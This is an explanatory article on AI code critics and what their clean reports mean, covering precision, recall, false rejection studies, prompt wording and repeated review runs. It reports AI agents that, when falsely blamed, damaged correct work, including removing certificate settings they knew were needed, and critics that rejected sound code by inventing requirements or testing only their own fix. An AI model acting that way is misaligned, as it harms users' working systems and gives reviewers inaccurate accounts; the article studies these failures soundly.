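# When Should an AI Critic Say It Has Nothing More Worth Raising?

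## What does it mean for a critic to have nothing more to raise?

An AI critic is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that looks for faults in a piece of work. The work may be a computer program, a mathematical proof, a scientific paper or a company's accounts, and a person or another AI system may have written it. Critics are most common in software, because programmers now use AI to produce more code than they have time to read. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that OpenAI's reviewer alone was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company by October 2025.

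A critic can nearly always come up with another objection, and many of its objections are trivial or mistaken. Readers learn little from the fact that a critic objected if it objects to everything, and when it raises nothing, they have to work out why. So whoever builds or uses a critic needs to decide when it should stop and what it is claiming when it does.

### What critics read and return

In the simplest arrangement, a critic receives a question and an answer, and returns comments attached to passages of the answer. OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), worked this way. Newer critics read far more. The service described in Anthropic's *Code Review* reads a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code, along with the surrounding code. Several AI agents search in parallel, each for a different class of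 fault, and a further step checks each suspected fault against what the code does. Confirmed faults appear as comments on the relevant lines, marked "Important", "Nit" or, for bugs that predate the change, "Pre-existing".

What happens after a critic finishes depends on who or what uses its output. A developer picks the comments to act on, and a paper's author does much the same with a critic's notes on a draft. A merge gate, a program that admits a change to the shared code only if it passes certain checks, may act on a critic's verdict without human review. A training process uses the verdicts to reward or penalise another model. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate an over-sensitive critic in training, where the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible, but they built the version for human readers to raise fewer, more certain objections.

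All four users may at some point receive a clean report: the critic's statement that it has nothing, or nothing further, worth raising.

### Ten comments on one code change

A finding is any objection a critic raises, whether true or false. An important problem is a real fault that the person responsible for the work would want fixed before relying on it. A nitpick is a true finding that is too minor to be worth the reader's time. Human reviewers make nitpicks too, and Google's *How to write code review comments* advises reviewers to label them "Nit:" so that authors don't think the changes are required.

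A false alarm is a finding that describes a fault the work does not have. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gives an example. A developer had added two log messages, one for when a system scales up and one for when it scales down, and ChatGPT warned that having both could produce duplicates. The two lines were in opposite branches of an "if", so the program could never print both. The researchers also evaluated ChatGPT comments that had no match in the human reviews, and 32% of these were generic. They were requests to double-check the change, questions about whether anything else needed changing, or summaries of the change. They identified no fault, but somebody still has to read comments like these.

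An invented example shows how to count important problems. A developer rewrites an online shop's refund code, and the new code has four of them. Any customer can claim a refund on somebody else's order, a refund can exceed the price paid, foreign refunds use the wrong exchange rate, and the program pays a refund twice when the bank is slow to reply.

The critic posts ten comments. Three are about important problems: the open access, the missing upper limit and the exchange rate. Four are true but minor, such as those about a misspelt variable name and an out-of-date note. The other three are false. One of these is that empty orders will cause a crash, when an earlier line already rejects empty orders. None of the ten mentions the double payment.

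Precision is the share of findings that are right. It is 70% if we count the seven of ten comments that are true, but 30% if we count only the three that were worth raising, so anyone who quotes a precision figure has to say which they mean. Recall is the share of existing problems that the critic finds. Here the critic found three of the four important ones, or 75%. A clean report at this point would be wrong, because the shop would still pay some customers twice.

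Deleting the seven useless comments would raise precision to 100% on either reading, but recall would stay at 75% and the clean report would be just as wrong.

In practice, too, many true criticisms are not worth raising. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing warnings from FindBugs, an older, rule-based program that searches Java code for patterns that lead to bugs. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, they reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but did not matter enough to fix. Google's engineers came to call any warning that prompts no useful action an "effective false positive", even when the fault is real. Counting these warnings is a sensible way to measure how much a tool annoys developers, but a risky way to judge importance, because the count includes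 serious faults that developers misunderstood and ignored.

Recall is harder to measure. The 75% figure could be calculated only because the example came with a full list of problems, and nobody has such a list for real commercial code. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* gives this as the reason companies usually measure the share of comments that lead to a code change. Trębacz and colleagues put that share at 52.7% for OpenAI's reviewer, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

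In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 past code changes that had each introduced one bug, later found and fixed. They ran nine AI reviewers on the original changes to see how many of these bugs the reviewers missed. The strongest caught about a third. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, wrote useful comments 78.0% of the time but caught 8.1% of the known bugs. The changes may also contain unlabelled bugs, so 8.1% is its recall on known bugs only. Still, a developer who trusts the tool because its comments are useful would have little reason to assume that code is free of bugs when it makes no comment.

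Prevalence, the last of the basic quantities, is the share of submitted work that has an important problem before anyone reviews it. It affects how far to believe a critic, even when the critic stays the same. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) calculates this effect for AI reviewers of short functions. If 10% of the functions had a defect, 34.7% of the reviewers' rejections would fall on correct code. If 30% had one, 12.1% would. These figures use the more favourable of the study's two sets of correctness labels; under the other, they are 59.2% and 27.3%.

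### Four things "no further issues" can mean

Suppose the critic of the refund code writes "No further issues" after its ten comments. The developer could take this as any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence: the code has no other faults, the critic looked for more and found none, it found more but none worth the developer's time, or it ran out of time or money.

Saying that the code has no other faults is a claim about the work itself, and only something close to a proof could establish it. Such proofs exist for narrow properties. For example, a tool may be able to prove that a program never reads past the end of a list, whatever the input. But a proof covers only the property it is about. Even a flawless proof that the refund code meets its specification doesn't rule out faults caused by slow banks if the specification doesn't cover them. So for most work, no critic has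 enough evidence to claim that no other faults exist.

When a critic says it looked and found nothing more, it is making a claim about its search. A record of which files it read, which tests it ran, and what kinds of fault it looked for can support that claim. In the refund example, the claim could be accurate even though the double payment bug is still in the code. How much it should reassure the developer depends on how often this critic finds such problems when they exist. An auditor who writes "nothing has come to our attention" is making a similarly modest claim.

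If the critic found more but judged none of it worth raising, its evidence is the list of findings it held back. Each one has to be minor by the developer's standards, which may differ from the critic's. On GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, OpenAI's reviewer posts only findings graded P0 or P1 in priority, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. Code on which it posts nothing could still have any number of lesser faults. Anthropic's sample instructions show how a critic can disclose that it held findings back. The critic posts at most five nits, gives the number of the rest, and opens with "No blocking issues" if it found only nits.

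A log of time or spending shows whether a critic ran out of budget. If it did, its stopping is no evidence about the part of the work it never reached. Anthropic's service makes this case visible to human readers by titling a review that hits its time limit "Code review timed out" and by leaving an explanatory comment when the customer's spending cap prevents a review. But it gives GitHub the same "neutral" result after a timeout as after a completed review, so a merge gate that reads only the result cannot tell them apart.

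Some messages fit several of these meanings at once. According to GitHub's documentation, when its AI assistant Copilot finds nothing to flag in the Visual Studio editor, the developer sees "Copilot did not comment on any files". The developer can't tell from this message whether the code is sound or the review was shallow.

### Approving and declining to judge

Approving work authorizes it to go ahead, whereas reporting no problems does not. At Google, a reviewer approves a code change by marking it "looks good to me", and the author may then add it to the codebase once the remaining comments and approvals are in order. A reviewer can approve code that has known minor flaws, or find no fault and still refuse the change because, for example, the company no longer wants the feature.

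GitHub now separates its critic's assessment of a change from approval of that change. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review includes comments and an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but that assessment does not count towards the approvals a change needs. Administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that does count, though this feature is off by default. Anthropic instead left approval to people when it launched its service, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Pereira and colleagues favor the cautious approach because a critic that misses two in three known bugs is a poor choice as the only check on a merge.

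A critic may also decline to judge, reporting that it cannot tell whether there is a problem and that a bigger budget would not help. The refund code may breach the shop's contract with its bank, but a critic that has never seen the contract can only pass the question on.

A committee of the standards body OASIS distinguished four outcomes for older code-checking tools while discussing *Change draft for #317* (2019), part of its work on a common format for the tools' results. "Fail" means the tool proved a violation, and "pass" means it proved there was none. "Open" means it found no violation but could not rule one out. "Review" means the tool cannot check the rule and a person should look. Most clean reports from AI critics belong under "open", though a hurried reader will easily mistake them for "pass".

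### When to stop looking and what to report

Every clean report depends on two separate decisions. The search stopping rule determines when the critic stops looking, and the reporting threshold determines how likely and important a finding must be for the critic to raise it.

Psychologists make much the same distinction for people who search images, such as radiologists and airport baggage screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a searcher has one threshold for how much evidence makes an item count as a target and another for how long to search before answering that there is none. Either threshold can cause misses. When targets become rare, searchers demand more evidence before they report one, and the share of targets they miss can rise from about 10% to 30% or 40%. Language models also have both thresholds,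 though they may not behave like baggage screeners.

In the refund example, the critic may have missed the double payment because it stopped before it reached the code that handles slow banks. More searching would fix that. Or it may have noticed the problem but left it out because it rated it unlikely. In that case, a lower threshold for reporting problems would help, but another hour of searching might not. The critic doesn't mention the problem in either case, so the developer can't tell from its silence which one happened.

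Trębacz and colleagues varied the reviewer's reporting threshold and its computation budget in separate experiments. They set the threshold with written instructions, which ranged from raising only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Even with a small budget, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. Extra budget mostly made its confidence more accurate and reduced its false alarms. A longer search therefore need not produce more comments, because the reviewer can use some of the effort to check its suspicions and drop the wrong ones. The test could not score new discoveries, though, so it may understate what the extra searching found.

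Some products tie the two settings together. Anthropic's local `/code-review` command has a single effort level. At low settings it reports only the most certain findings, and at high settings it searches more broadly and also reports less certain ones. This is convenient, but a user who wants a long search and a short report may have to ask for the short report separately.

### Critics that always or never give a clean report

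Suppose 30 of every 100 code changes have an important problem. A critic that gives every change a clean report is wrong 30% of the time, and a developer who already knows that rate learns nothing from its reports. If a critic instead objects to every change, the chance that a given change is faulty is still 30% after it objects. Its individual comments may be useful, but the fact that it objected doesn't help the developer tell which changes are faulty.

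A critic that objects to 24 of the 30 faulty changes and 7 of the 70 sound ones would give 69 clean reports, 6 of them to faulty changes. A clean report from this critic therefore lowers the chance of an important problem from 30% to about 9%. Clean reports carry information only when sound work gets them more often than faulty work does.

In Anthropic's own use, its review service raised nothing on 16% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and on 69% of those under 50 lines. We would expect this difference from a working critic, because short changes have less room for faults. To know whether the reviews that raised nothing can be trusted, someone would have to find out how many of them missed an important problem.

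## Why do AI critics object to work that is correct?

A critic's false rejection rate is the share of sound work that it rejects, and its false acceptance rate is the share of faulty work that it passes. Researchers who test critics on programs already labeled sound or faulty have mostly found the false rejection rate to be well above the false acceptance rate. They have also found that some of the programs labeled sound had bugs, so the critics were right to reject them.

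### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen first reported the problem in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025). In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), they measured it on three public collections of short programming tasks. Each task came with a written requirement, a program that was supposed to be correct and a version with a bug. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read one program at a time and, without running it, judged whether it met the requirement.

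The models received the question in three forms. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for a brief explanation of either answer. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

Sabry Farrag, who repeated the experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, averaged the original results across models and collections. False rejection rose from 41.9% with the shortest prompt to 60.7% with the longest, while false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The increase in false rejection varied widely between models. On one collection, the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected rose from 26.2% to 73.2%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's share rose by less than ten percentage points on all three collections.

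In all three prompts, the verdict came before the explanation. A model that answers without reasoning beforehand had therefore already rejected the program when it began to explain, so the change in its verdict must have come from the request for an explanation rather than from writing one. Many people would expect such a request to make the model more careful, since having to explain a decision usually has that effect on a person.

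### An answer key with mistakes in it

Farrag ran the same prompts in November 2026 on six newer models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Before scoring the models, Farrag checked whether the programs labelled correct were actually correct.

The Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) collection supplied 533 of the 737 pairs of programs. In the tests Jin and Chen released for it, each test defined a function containing three checks but never called it. Any program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 "correct" programs and 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag fixed the tests so that the checks ran, 26 of the "correct" programs failed, as did every buggy program.

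The 533 pairs also shared only 91 different correct programs, so a single wrong label could count against a critic many times. Eight programs labelled correct were actually faulty, and they appeared in 46 of the pairs. Of the programs labelled buggy, 28 differed from a correct one only in their indentation, which the longest prompt told the models to ignore. A critic that followed this instruction and accepted those programs lost marks.

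Farrag removed the programs whose labels did not survive stronger tests and added Java translations of one collection, leaving 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. On these audited labels, the models falsely rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked for a bare verdict and 16.0% when asked for an explanation and a fix. All six models became stricter, and false rejections for the same model and program rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). The extra strictness caught hardly any more bugs, because false acceptance was already down to 1.0% and fell only to 0.8%.

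### Objections that turned out to be right

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, so Farrag looked for valid inputs that caused failures in the 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one critic had rejected under the longest prompt. At least 77 had a real defect, 29 were ambiguous, and the search found nothing wrong with 23.

One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. Given 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The audit missed this error, and the task's own example contains the same kind of mistake. Any critic that rejected this program would have been recorded as over-critical.

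This last check found 39 defects that earlier checks had missed. Of these, 28 were in Java translations, and many were specific to Java, such as integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its type. In 29 of the 39 cases, a critic that rejected the program had named the defect in its explanation. Using the corrected labels, which Farrag calls adjudicated labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% when critics gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

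| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels, with Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels, with Java added | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows both use the original scoring, so the corrected labels can't explain the drop between them. Newer models probably explain much of it, but the settings and access method also changed, and Farrag could not separate their effects. Most of the drop from the second row to the last reflects better labels. A much weaker version of the claim that critics over-criticise therefore still holds. The richer prompt still produces about 1.6 times as many false rejections as the bare one, but the totals are far smaller.

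The adjudicated rates may be a little too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that critics had rejected. Any faulty programs that all the critics accepted are still counted as correct. It is also unclear how to count 29 programs that fail only at a numeric limit, for example on extremely large integers. If these count as correct, the two rates become 5.0% and 8.7%. An objection to such a program is true, but whether it is important or a nitpick depends on whether anyone will ever give the program a number that large.

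Human graders miss errors in mathematics too. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reread solutions to olympiad-level problems that had received full marks but that an AI critic had rejected. Eight of Gemini 3 Pro's ten rejections identified a critical error that the graders had missed, but 18 of 20 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, were nonsense. A "false" rejection from a strong critic may therefore reflect a grading error, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of a weak critic.

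The adjudicated rates were also used to calculate the earlier figure that 34.7% of rejections would be of correct code if 10% of programs were buggy. Farrag calculates that, out of 100 programs, a critic asked for explanations and fixes would reject 9.9 of the 10 buggy ones and 5.3 of the 90 correct ones, or only one correct program in 17. If the critic were asked only for a verdict, about a quarter of its rejections would be of correct code.

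### Repairs to programs that worked

With the longest prompt, the models also wrote corrected programs, which Farrag ran. When the models rejected a program that the audited labels counted as correct, they supplied 406 usable fixes. Of these, 335 passed the tests, 50 failed and 21 did not run, so 17.5% of the fixes broke the program, judging by the tests. Leaving out the programs that later proved defective raises the share to 28.9% (35 of 121), though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. By comparison, 93.1% of the fixes to programs that were really buggy passed.

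A critic's proposed fix can also be used to test its objection. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the fix side by side. If the two behave identically, or if only the fix fails, the filter overturns the rejection. In their experiment, the filter cut the average false rejection rate on one collection from 54.8% to 16.3%. When Farrag applied it to 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs, it overturned only 62. Many of the others stood because the critic's objection had merit. In 82 cases the program and the fix gave different outputs on some input, and in 64 of these the requirement allowed that input. The requirement supported the fix's output 57 times and the original program's output twice.

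A critic that can run code may not use it to check its suspicions. Farrag gave 300 programs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had permission to run Python. Codex accepted no buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct. In 171 reviews it ran or tried to run something, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Such a run can show that the fix works but not that the original was broken, yet all 171 reviews ended in rejection.

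### The same task, from 2% to 59%

Models differ widely in how often they reject correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe a chip before it is made. Each pair had a correct version and a buggy one, and simulation had confirmed every label. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct designs, and GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. In total, the models made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs.

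These results suggest that bad labels don't explain the whole problem. Mahmud had also audited the simulations, yet GPT-4.1 still rejected more than half of the designs that passed. But one label was wrong here too. All 12 models rejected a design labeled "correct", and it turned out not to match its specification.

A larger or newer-sounding model is not always less likely to reject correct work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4% of the correct designs, several times as many as the smaller Haiku 5.5. But in Farrag's experiment, Haiku rejected 18.6% of the audited correct programs under the longest prompt, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. Haiku's false rejection rate depends on the task, the prompt and the labels, so a figure from one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

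Asking again does not help much either. Mahmud took five answers from each of three models and used the majority answer, which gave no improvement. All five answers agreed on 93–94% of the designs. The models made the same mistakes each time, which suggests the mistakes have causes worth looking for.

### Requests that presuppose a fault

The instruction "Find the problems in this code" implies that there are some. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such wording matters by giving eight models the same code with different instructions. One version asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and the other asked it to "identify potential violations" of them.

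All eight models flagged more code when asked for violations. On a set of C and C++ snippets, half of them vulnerable and half harmless, they flagged on average 19.6 percentage points more of the vulnerable snippets, but also 18.3 points more of the harmless ones. Precision barely changed, so the wording did not make the models better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code.

Checking for compliance and hunting for violations are arguably different jobs, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge, so some difference in results is reasonable. They therefore ran a second test that kept the job the same and changed only the stated stakes. Some prompts noted that recognising safe code prevents needless delays, and others that missing a vulnerability can lead to a security breach. The share of vulnerable code flagged differed by about 25 points between the two, an even larger gap than in the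 first test. Nearly all of it came from the remark about delays, which made the models more lenient. With the warning about breaches, the models flagged almost exactly the same share as with a neutral request. Perhaps a plain request for a security review already makes a model look for faults, so a warning adds little.

It is less clear that a presumption of fault explains Jin and Chen's results. Their longest prompt leans towards rejection, since a model that answers yes has nothing to write for the other two steps. But the middle prompt asked the model to explain its verdict either way, and in Farrag's replication that prompt alone accounted for 3.4 points of the 5.4-point rise in false rejections. Jin and Chen suggest that the longer prompts may have implied a stricter standard, such as good programming practice. They tried only one wording of each prompt, so they could not tell whether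 this was the cause.

A related idea, with good evidence from outside code review, is that models tend to agree with whatever a request takes for granted. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents finish a piece of work or take over finished work, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. Of 14 models, the worst damaged the correct work in 60.06% of runs. In one case, somebody blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The agent found that no replacement was available and recognised that removing the certificate's settings would cut off secure connections, but it removed the settings anyway.

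*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives a smaller example. A model received an arithmetic problem that mentioned no prices, along with a question about the total in dollars. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the total could not be determined. When the question added that Jones sold each item for $3, the model answered $42 and did not mention that the price was missing from the problem.

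Neither experiment quite matches a critic's situation. Mao and colleagues deliberately kept the agents from checking the accusation, whereas a critic has the code. They also made the accusation outright, while a request for a review only hints at one. Farrag mentions agreement with the premise as a possible reason models edit correct code, but did not test it. So for critics, the effect of wording is well established, but the idea that agreeableness causes it is still a conjecture.

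### Verdicts that come before reasons

Mahmud tested a more mechanical cause, the order in which the critic gives its verdict and its reason. A language model writes from beginning to end and cannot go back to change the start. The standard format in the hardware experiment put the verdict before a short reason. GPT-4.1 mini rejected one correct design and then wrote, "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect. The code is correct." In 15 answers, the reason contradicted the verdict, whether the verdict was a rejection or an approval. All 15 verdicts were correct when the reason had to come first.

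Mahmud then took the three models that gained most from the change and tested two parts of it separately. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the design step by step after the verdict tripled the length of their answers but did not raise accuracy. Doing both raised accuracy by 13 points, and GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%.

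The change also made two of the models miss more bugs. GPT-4.1 now passed 8.8% of the buggy designs instead of 1.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini passed 14.0% instead of 2.6%. Part of the improvement was therefore a general shift towards leniency. Gemma 4, the third model, rejected fewer correct designs without missing any more bugs. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

This helps explain why asking for reasons made critics harsher in Jin and Chen's experiment, where the reasons came after the verdict, and less harsh in Mahmud's, where they came before. But the order cannot be the only cause. Farrag ran Claude Haiku 5.5 at a high effort setting, and its false rejection rate on the audited labels still rose from 10.8% to 18.6% when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix.

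### Invented requirements and missing context

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting programs labelled correct. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example on which it would fail. In 14.1%, the model had added a requirement of its own. Another quarter made mistaken claims about boundary cases or misread the requirements. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so these critics were mostly alleging that the programs failed. Some of the allegations must have been true, given what Farrag later found in the same collections.

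Mahmud found similar patterns in hardware. Models faulted designs for lacking a particular timing or reset method that the specification never mentioned, or for using legal features of the language. They also got the language's rules wrong. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash was 98% confident that one design would cut off part of a number because the number started out four bits wide, but the language automatically widens it to the eight bits the result needs.

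Such explanations may not be what causes the mistaken objections. A critic that has already decided to reject the work has to justify the rejection, and it could do so by inventing a requirement. The studies show what critics say when they are wrong, but not that telling them to stick to the stated requirements would make them wrong less often.

Sometimes the critic has read the work correctly but doesn't know what its intended readers know. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a critic that accepted eight of 11 valid proofs. One of the proofs it rejected inverted each entry of a matrix. The critic called the proof flawed because the stated conditions allowed some of these entries to be zero, which would make that step impossible. Specialists assume these entries are positive, but nobody had written this down. A referee might reasonably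 ask the author to state this assumption, but would not reject the proof.

The critic's standard may also be higher than the reader's. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a critic rejected one solution at every stage, while human referees judged it correct, subject to minor revisions. If the critic was objecting to the same small flaws that the referees wanted revised, it made no factual mistake, but its threshold for rejection was too strict.

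More context should reduce these objections, but the effect was modest in the only direct test. Farrag showed the critics what happened when each program ran on the examples in its requirement. False rejection fell by 1.5 points on the audited labels, with no clear drop on the adjudicated ones. This is weak evidence about commercial software, because a short function with a full written requirement leaves a critic little context to miss, whereas a change to a large program may depend on conventions and decisions that are not recorded near the code.

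### Rewards for finding faults

The remaining possible cause is training. If developers reward a critic for each known bug it catches and seldom show it sound work, objecting carries no penalty, and the critic may learn to object to everything. We would expect such training to produce lopsided errors like those in the hardware experiment, but those errors could have other causes, including the prompt, which warned models not to assume that code was correct just because it was valid Verilog.

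None of these experiments compared critics trained with different rewards, so this explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same buggy programs. One copy would also be trained on sound programs, with a penalty for rejecting them. The test would then compare how often each copy rejects sound programs that neither has seen.

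## Does a critic run out of objections if it keeps looking?

In one large experiment, ten runs of a critic over the same code came nowhere near exhausting what it could find. If repeated runs soon turned up nothing new, developers would have a natural stopping point, and a clean report would at least mean that the critic had found everything it could. Loops in which a model revises the work after each review often settle down, but the work can still have serious faults when they do.

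### Searching twenty codebases

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, took 20 open-source codebases as they stood on 1 January 2025. They collected 2,457 bugs that were in the code on that date and that its maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten AI models then searched the old code for bugs, with no access to its history or the internet.

GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, stopped very early when it had to audit a whole codebase in one session. It reported 65 findings across all 20 codebases and caught under 1% of the maintainers' bugs. The researchers then split the files into 740 groups, gave each group its own session and supplied background on the project. This time Luna reported 2,774 findings and caught 7.6% of the bugs. The way the first search was set up had made Luna stop while there was still more it could find.

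Even with the files split up, no model's recall exceeded 20.8%. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug the maintainers had fixed, but most of the others were real too. A panel of AI agents checked a sample of findings by trying to trigger each bug, and confirmed about 85% of those it could decide. That figure may be slightly high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the same findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43.

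Precision measured this way has a low ceiling, because maintainers will go on fixing the old bugs for years. Paina and colleagues estimate that a tool that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would still score only 26% to 47%. The models scored far lower. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs the models reported would still be there after ten years. Many of these are presumably nitpicks, but some may be serious bugs that maintainers have never noticed.

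More effort brought more findings of about the same quality. From Luna's lowest effort setting to its highest, findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636 and recall from 5.3% to 17.3%, while precision barely moved, from 6.5% to 7.1%. Trębacz and colleagues found that a bigger budget mostly removed false alarms, but their reviewer read single code changes, which leave much less to find. Luna's precision didn't fall steadily as it searched harder, so a user couldn't have relied on a drop in precision to decide when to stop.

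### New findings in the next run

Paina and colleagues also ran Luna ten times at the same setting and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 five times. On average, one Luna run repeated only 57% of another's findings. The first five Luna runs produced 5,689 different findings, and the next five added 1,783 more.

The researchers described this pattern with a statistical model called a stable-beta process, which gives every possible finding its own fixed chance of appearing in a run. Some findings have a high chance and form a core that recurs across runs. The rest are an unlimited supply of rarer and rarer findings. The chances add up to a finite number, so each run reports a finite number of findings, but there is always something that no run has reported yet.

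The process has three parameters. The average number of findings in a run is α. The other two, c and σ, control how the chances are spread out, and a higher σ means a larger share of rare findings. A finding with chance p first appears in run r + 1 if the first r runs miss it and the next one reports it, which has probability p(1 − p)^r. Adding this up over all possible findings gives the expected number of new ones in run r + 1:

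α × (c + σ)/(c + 1) × (c + σ + 1)/(c + 2) × … × (c + σ + r − 1)/(c + r)

For Luna, the fitted values are α = 2,644, c = 0.254 and σ = 0.287. The second run should therefore bring 2,644 × 0.541/1.254, or about 1,141 new findings. Later runs bring fewer, but the number never reaches zero.

| Luna run | Expected new findings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,644 |
| 2 | 1,141 |
| 5 | 507 |
| 10 | 295 |
| 11 | 275 |
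| 101 | 55 |

The formula gives about 5,680 findings over the first five runs, close to the 5,689 the researchers counted. Muse Spark reports far more findings per run (α = 7,772, c = 0.172, σ = 0.263), and its sixth run should produce about 1,033 new ones.

### What five or ten runs can show

The researchers compared the stable-beta process with two models that assume a finite pool of findings. The simpler model gives every finding the same chance of appearing. It implies that Luna had only 7,577 findings to make, barely more than the 7,472 it had already made, which is hard to reconcile with how steadily new ones kept appearing. The other model lets the chances vary from finding to finding. Both fitted the data very badly when tested. The stable-beta process passed the same test, though only narrowly for Luna (p = 0.064, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as a failure).

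This is good evidence that an eleventh run would bring a few hundred new findings, but weak evidence that the supply is unlimited. A finding with one chance in 10,000 of appearing in a given run will almost certainly not turn up in ten runs, so ten runs can't show whether there are a thousand such findings or infinitely many. A finite pool with a different mix of common and rare findings might fit these results just as well. The figure for run 101 is therefore an extrapolation and could be far off. Some "new" findings may also be old ones in different words, because the AI judge that compared them sometimes misses a match.

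If a critic's supply of findings really is unlimited, most of them must eventually be worthless. The appendix counts a fault as a bug only if a maintainer would fix it when handed a ready-made fix, and a codebase has a finite number of those. If it has 10,000, then once a critic has made 40,000 different findings, at least 30,000 must be nitpicks or false alarms. But nobody knows the real number of bugs, so we can't say when most of a critic's findings will be worthless. Capture-recapture and Good-Turing methods use the overlap between runs to try to estimate what remains to be found.

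How often a finding recurs is some indication of its quality, but only a limited one. Findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs matched a maintainer's fix 10.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the findings of a single run.

Repeated runs also tend to miss the same bugs. An average Muse Spark run caught 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs, and five runs together caught only 26.7%. Other models found a bug 87% of the time when all nine Luna runs had found it, but only 5% of the time when none had. A critic can therefore keep producing new objections for a long time without finding many of the bugs it has missed.

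### A second round on the same document

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested a critic on work with far fewer errors to find than a codebase with thousands of bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. On average, it found 2.64 of the five in one pass and made 5.23 findings that matched none of them.

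In the fullest two-round version, the reviewer then wrote questions about the work, a separate session answered them in the author's place, and a new session reviewed the work again with those questions and answers. On average, this second round found another 0.37 planted errors and produced another 3.24 false findings per piece of work, or about nine false findings for each true one, compared with two in the first round. It found no further planted errors in half the pieces.

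A finding counts as "false" here if it did not match a planted error, so the label covers nitpicks and real faults that Song had not planted. Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and judged them all to be genuinely false, but most of the unmatched findings in the codebase experiment were real, so the 3.24 probably includes some true ones. Even those may not have been worth reading. On one program, the second round made seven new findings. One was a planted error, and the other six included speculative worries about speed, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases.

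Song's explanation is that a critic asked for new errors invents them once it has used up the real ones. This pressure may contribute, but it can't be the full explanation, because nearly half of the planted errors were still undiscovered after the first round. Song also tried a second review by a fresh session that saw only the work. Without earlier findings to improve on, that session still added 4.47 false findings, more than in any other version, and only 0.43 planted errors.

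A simpler explanation fits both experiments. The critic finds the easy errors in almost every pass, so the new objections in a second pass come disproportionately from suspicions that it raises less often and that are less well founded.

Talking to the author also gave the reviewer something other than the document to criticise. In a pilot, the prompt told the reviewer to check the author's answers, and in one case three of its four new findings were about those answers. Song rewrote the prompt to forbid such findings, but false findings fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. When the pilot added a third round on ten pieces of work, recall rose from 52% to 54% and precision fell from 18% to 14%.

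Extra passes may be more useful for filtering findings than for adding to them. Song ran three separate reviews and kept only findings that appeared in at least two. The result had an F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, of 0.393, compared with 0.376 for a single review. The gain is small, and Song does not report whether it could be due to chance.

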